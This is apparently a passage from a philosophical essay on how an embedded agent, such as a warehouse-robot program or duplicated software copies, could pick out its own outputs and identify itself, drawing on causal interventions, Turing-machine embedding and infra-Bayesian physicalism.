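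Studies of "naive" robots come close to this. The robot in *On the Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents* (2020) can move its motors but has no description of what they do. The robot in *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction* (2016) also has no information about what its commands do, and the paper compares its sensations to static on a screen. In *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (2018), the agent has no information about its environment or its own equipment. But all three papers keep motor commands separate from sensations from the start. They examine what the robot's outputs do, whereas the shuffled lines would test whether it can find its outputs.

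The test is easy if the learner remembers the random bits it sent. Each of its five outputs could be confused with any of fifteen other lines, giving 75 possible false matches, each of which still fits the data after k steps with probability (1/2)^k. After 17 steps, the expected number of false matches remaining is 75/131,072, or about 0.0006, provided that no sensor repeats an output. But the remembered bits already label the outputs, so the experimenter would have to weaken that memory gradually and see when the learner's score fell to chance.

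Even a poor memory would be enough. Suppose the learner must choose between two lines and remembers each bit correctly 75% of the time. Its own line will then match its memory 75% of the time, while the other line will match 50% of the time. If the learner picks the line with more matches after 70 steps, the chance of a mistake is about one in a thousand.

With no private memory, the learner should do no better than chance at telling its lines from the second machine's, because both would be analysing the same data. If it did better, the experimenter should look for a leak; the learner's own signals might arrive slightly sooner or draw down its power supply. Bodies have many such leaks, including the joint sensors that let the humanoid robot identify itself on camera.

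A leak can be useful even if nothing marks it as the learner's own. Suppose each machine has an extra line that repeats one of its own outputs and that the other machine doesn't receive. The experimenter shuffles this line in with the rest. A learner that looked for two lines with the same contents would find one of its outputs, without knowing in advance that either line was related to it. In that sense an agent can discover an output label that nobody gave it. But the rule works only because of how the experimenter connected the extra line. If that line repeated one of the other machine's outputs instead, the same rule would lead the learner to mistake that output for its own.

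## Whether finding what is controlled also finds the controller

Suppose the right output is marked after all, so the agent with two lights can conclude that L is the system its actions control. If "I" referred to whatever fits the control description, the agent would have to conclude "I am L", which is false because the agent is not a light.

Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines a case with a similar gap. He sees a man with an ink spot on his collar, doesn't know he is looking in a mirror, and thinks "his collar is stained". He could wave, see the figure wave back, and establish that he controls it. The ink is on his own collar, not on the image he controls, so to conclude "my collar is stained" he would also have to know that a mirror image shows the person who controls it.

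### Lamps, cursors and remote vehicles

A woman at her desk moves a cursor, switches on a lamp and steers a small vehicle round the car park. Her hands, the cursor, the lamp and the vehicle all respond to her actions, so the control description fits them all.

Counting only direct effects would not solve the problem. Her muscles move her hand, her hand moves the mouse, and the mouse moves the cursor. Her hand is a more direct effect than the cursor, but her muscles are more direct than her hand, and the nerve impulses that drive them are more direct still. The warehouse program's most direct effect is a voltage in a cable, several steps before any wheeled machine moves. We can't stop counting at the edge of the agent's body, because the description was supposed to find that body. The number of steps also depends on which variables the world model contains. If the model represents only her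 decisions and the cursor, the cursor is a direct effect. Adding a variable for her hand makes the cursor an indirect effect, although the physical setup is the same.

Another repair keeps whatever responds nearly all the time. Suppose her records cover 200 days, and her hand responded on all of them, the lamp on 120 and the vehicle on 15. A rule that keeps whatever responded on at least 95% of days keeps only the hand. This rule needs no "my" beyond the one already on her records, and it works fairly well for people, although it leaves out hair and any limb in plaster. For the warehouse program, it picks R1 if the program drives R1 every day. R1 may then be the program's body, but the program runs on a server and would keep running if R1 fell off the ramp.

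She could also require that the thing send sensations back, since she can feel her hand but not the lamp. That excludes the lamp, but only because something already marks certain sensations as hers, so this repair does bring "my" back, through the sensations she receives.

Another approach is to look for the agent's boundary in the data without starting from an output. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes an algorithm that looks for groups of variables that are nearly independent of everything outside their boundary. In simulations, it quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, so it would probably merge the woman with her vehicle too. The post suggests that an effective agent's boundary lies where the agent can have a useful policy from inputs to outputs, but to use that criterion, we need to know which variables are its inputs and outputs.

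### The process that chooses

None of these repairs picks out whatever makes the decisions. In the warehouse, the order of causes is:

server's circuits → drive command → R1's position

To find what the command controls, the program intervenes on it. The intervention disregards the server's circuits, so the state they were in beforehand is the same whatever the setting:

P(earlier server state | do(command = forward)) = P(earlier server state | do(command = wait)).

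R1's position passes the test for being controlled, and the earlier state of the server fails it, however much data the program collects. (The server's later state does pass, since the server stores a record of the command. But so does the log on an engineer's laptop.)

The best repair is to trace causes back from the output, which the program could do by experiment. Suppose R1 can press a button on either of two servers, and each button delays its server by half a second. If the program's commands go out late only after R1 presses the button on server A, the commands come from server A.

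This search also needs a stopping point. The command depends on the server's circuits, but also on the electricity supply, the customer who ordered the parcel and the engineer who wrote the code. The search can reasonably stop at the process that compares "forward" with "wait" and sends one of them. The electricity supply makes that comparison possible but doesn't determine which command is sent.

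The repaired description is "the process that selects this command". It uses the output label the agent already had, without adding another "my". But it now identifies the agent by the output it produces rather than by what it controls, much as the rule for "I" identifies a speaker as whoever produces the word. The program could trace its command back to server A even if the command moved nothing.

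### An agent that moves nothing

A woman whose whole body is paralysed, but who can still hear and feel, thinks "I can't move". If "I" referred to the system her actions control, it would refer to nothing. Yet her thought seems to be true and about her. Her case is a reconstruction, and it reverses Avicenna's case of the floating man, who cannot sense anything.

"The system my actions used to control" fits her body. But if the agent is a program that has never controlled a robot, the description fits nothing, and if the program's old robot has been dismantled for scrap, it fits a heap of metal. Which system fits "the system my actions would control if someone repaired the connection" depends on the repair, because a technician could connect the program to R1 or to R2. We could specify that the repair must restore the connection to *her own* body, but that brings "my" back into the description.

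A better repair is to include mental actions among the things one controls. The paralysed woman can count backwards from a hundred, call up a tune, or turn her attention from the voices in the room to the ache in her back. A disconnected program can likewise choose which route to calculate next, which changes the contents of its memory. If something already marks these decisions as the agent's, the repair needs no new "my". It also brings the controlled system closer to the controller, since both are now in the same head or the same computer. But the two are still different things, because the tune she calls up is not her, just as the cursor was not.

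If she couldn't direct her thoughts either, no description based on control would fit her, but she would still have sensations. Howell argues that self-reference rests on descriptive knowledge about the self, which we have because we are conscious of our own sensations. A description such as "whoever feels this ache" would fit her even if she had no outputs at all. It avoids "my" by pointing at a sensation, so "this ache" replaces the output label.

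### Two machines and two lights

Two robots that shared a random seed could not learn which light each controlled, because both lights matched both robots' bits. Suppose, similarly, that the agent that drives L runs on machine 1, while machine 2 drives R with the same program, inputs and seed. The agent knows the setup but not which machine it is on.

Has the agent failed to find itself, or does the description now fit two systems? That depends on what "my output" means, as we can see by setting different things to 1:

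| What someone sets to 1 | P(L lights up) | P(R lights up) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1's bit | 1 | 1/2 |
| Machine 2's bit | 1/2 | 1 |
| The program's output, wherever it runs | 1 | 1 |

If "my output" means the bit that leaves this particular machine, the description fits exactly one light, which is L for machine 1, but the agent can't find out which light its output goes to. If "my output" means whatever the program returns, the description fits both lights, as the agent already knows, and "the system" should have been "the systems". The agent succeeds in referring to its output in both cases.

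The agent can't carry out the interventions in the table's first two rows, because any reason machine 1 has for departing from the pattern is also a reason for machine 2. To tell which light is its own, the agent needs something to happen to one machine and not the other. For example, suppose each machine's hardware accidentally flips one bit in a hundred, independently of the other's, and each machine records the bit that actually went out. The two bits then differ on any given step with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and the first difference shows each machine which light is its own. The chance of no difference in 350 steps is 0.9802^350, or about one in a thousand. This wouldn't work if each machine recorded only the bit it had meant to send, because the two records would be the same. Both machines would see the same light disagree with the record, and neither could tell whose hardware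 had flipped its bit.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* offers a way to describe what the agent is missing. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, and he argues that the objects of belief are properties, because properties can serve as objects of belief in some cases where propositions can't. Even if the agent knows every true proposition about the room, including that machine 1 drives L, it still doesn't know whether it has the property of being on machine 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, locating oneself in this sense means finding oneself among possible individuals, which need not involve place or time.

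Which meaning of "my output" is better depends on what the agent has to decide. Suppose a fuse blows whenever both lights come on. An agent that counts only its own machine's bit as its output, and treats the other as an independent coin flip, will think that sending a 1 has a one-half chance of blowing the fuse. In fact the fuse is certain to blow, so for this decision the agent should count both lights as its output. But if a technician is about to unplug machine 2 and the agent wants to know whether it will keep running, it needs to know which machine it is on.

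Real duplicates are rarely this exact. Meulemans and colleagues note that agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as when several AI systems come from the same base model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to a task. The more weakly the second machine's bits correlate with the first's, the less reason there is to count R as controlled.

*Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) identifies an agent with its policy, the mapping from its states to its actions, so two copies with the same policy are one agent by definition. This works for the two machines while their inputs match. But if machine 1 sees a 0 on the wall and machine 2 sees a 1, the same policy can send different bits to the two lights. Then it's hard to see what we gain by calling them one agent.

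Engineers who move software agents between servers need a way to treat one copy as the original. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that two copies can have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are. Its migration protocol authorises one of them to resume as the sole continuation, but neither copy could tell from its memories which one was authorised.

### Searching a world model for a program

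An agent that knew its own program could look for the place in its world model where that program runs. It would then find the process that chooses, whether or not the process moves anything. The agent's world model can include the agent itself. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* explains that a model can represent a world larger than itself, including one that contains the model, if it works out details only on demand. Some questions put to such a model have no computable answer, and others take more time to answer than the agent has.

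One proposal makes the search exact by treating both the agent and the world model as Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. We can draw it as a diagram in which circles stand for its internal states. Each arrow between circles has a label that gives the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Call the agent's machine A and the world model's machine M. A is embedded in M if we can pair their states so that:

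1. every starting state of A has a partner in M; and
2. whenever p in A is paired with q in M, and an arrow leads from p to p′, an arrow with the same label leads from q to some q′ that is paired with p′.

M's diagram then contains a working replica of A's. A computer can check this quickly, but the definition poorly suits an agent in the world, because once M starts running the replica, it does nothing else until the replica has finished. Nothing else in the warehouse could change while the program was running. A weaker version allows detours between the matching arrows. M can then update the robots' positions between two steps of the agent's calculation, or leave the replica for good if an anvil falls on the server.

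Both versions look for A exactly as written. If an engineer rewrote the program to give the same answers by different steps, the search could miss it. We could look instead for any machine that computes the same function as A, but no general method can decide whether two Turing machines compute the same function.

These conditions pick out neither the cursor nor R1, and they still apply if someone cuts R1's drive wire. But if the model contains two duplicates, A has two replicas, and the conditions favour neither. A very simple A will also have replicas in many unrelated places. For example, a machine that only copies a bit into the next cell has a replica wherever the world model copies a bit in the same way.

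The search starts from A's complete diagram. An engineer can supply that diagram, but an agent that runs the search itself needs the right one. If someone gave it another program's diagram, it would find that program. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent. The paper describes the agent by its input-output behaviour, so it too starts with the agent's outputs already picked out.

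### Which programs the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces the search for a replica with a test of dependence. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel give each hypothesis two parts. One describes the ways the physical universe could be, and the other describes the outputs that programs could have. The hypothesis also links the two, for example by matching the number on a calculator's screen with the output of the program that multiplies 7 by 9. An operation called the bridge transform uses these links to determine which programs are running.

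In the simplest case, one program has two possible outputs, 0 and 1. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.3. The program isn't needed to explain this overlap, so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the output made no difference to anything physical, this lower bound would be 0.

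In this theory, the agent represents its beliefs as a set of distributions, without ranking them, and judges each policy by its worst case in the set. The theory can't use ordinary probabilities throughout because an agent that was certain of a program's output would have no alternative output to compare.

To find itself, the agent applies the test to its own source code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers what its code might do with a red room as input, such as lifting its left hand or its right. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, the universe runs the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

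This is close to the control description, because the agent tests what depends on its output. But the agent concludes that its program, the controller, is running, not that it is the thing that depends on the output. It can conclude this without finding out where the program is running.

The disconnected agent passes the test as long as its decisions leave some physical trace. If a hypothesis describes every memory cell on the server, a program that decides on "forward" leaves different memory contents from one that decides on "wait", so the universe runs the program even with the drive wire cut. If a hypothesis describes only the positions of the robots, it contains no evidence that the program is running. In Kosoy and Appel's original version, the agent could never be certain that a program wasn't running, because a finer description of the world might always reveal it. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic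 Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced a version of the bridge transform that allows this certainty, so a hypothesis can describe a world in which the agent is absent. According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of how such agents learn.

For the two machines, the theory treats the program's output as what varies, and both lights vary with it. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies with the same history doesn't matter and isn't even well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but if someone moves them side by side and then replaces them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is hard to say when the two copies became one. An agent that follows this theory would not ask which machine it is on. Kosoy and Appel are less sure that people can do without that question, and suggest that an agent that isn't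 a perfect physicalist may need an extra theory to predict which of several copies "I" will experience.

The theory has a rule for which outputs count as the agent's own. The rule covers cases where someone runs the agent's code with a false memory, such as a memory of having driven R1 off a ramp. The agent counts an output as its own only if the universe also ran its code on each earlier part of the remembered history, and only if it would have taken the actions it remembers. It treats the output of any other run as an outside event. Gaps in time don't matter, so an agent switched off overnight still counts its outputs the next morning as its own. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

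Kosoy and Appel fix the agent's possible actions and observations in advance, include its code among the programs, and supply a rule that translates the code's outputs into actions. They also acknowledge assuming that the agent has access to its own source code. So their theory still has an output label, attached to a program instead of a wire.

The new label is harder to attach to the wrong thing. A program can obtain its own text by quining, a way of writing code that reproduces itself without reading a file. A technician can swap two robots' receivers without changing the program that drives them, but to make a correctly written quine return another program's text, she would have to change the quine itself, and it would then no longer be a quine. The way the program is built links it to its text, as the wiring linked "@" to R1, and the program never has to recognise the text as its own.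 The label doesn't distinguish identical copies, however, since they all return the same text.

A person's source code would have to describe all her neurons and how they interact, and nobody has ever seen such a description. Searching for the paralysed woman's program might tell a scientist what her "I" refers to, but it can't be how she thinks of herself, because she thinks "I can't move" without seeing the program.
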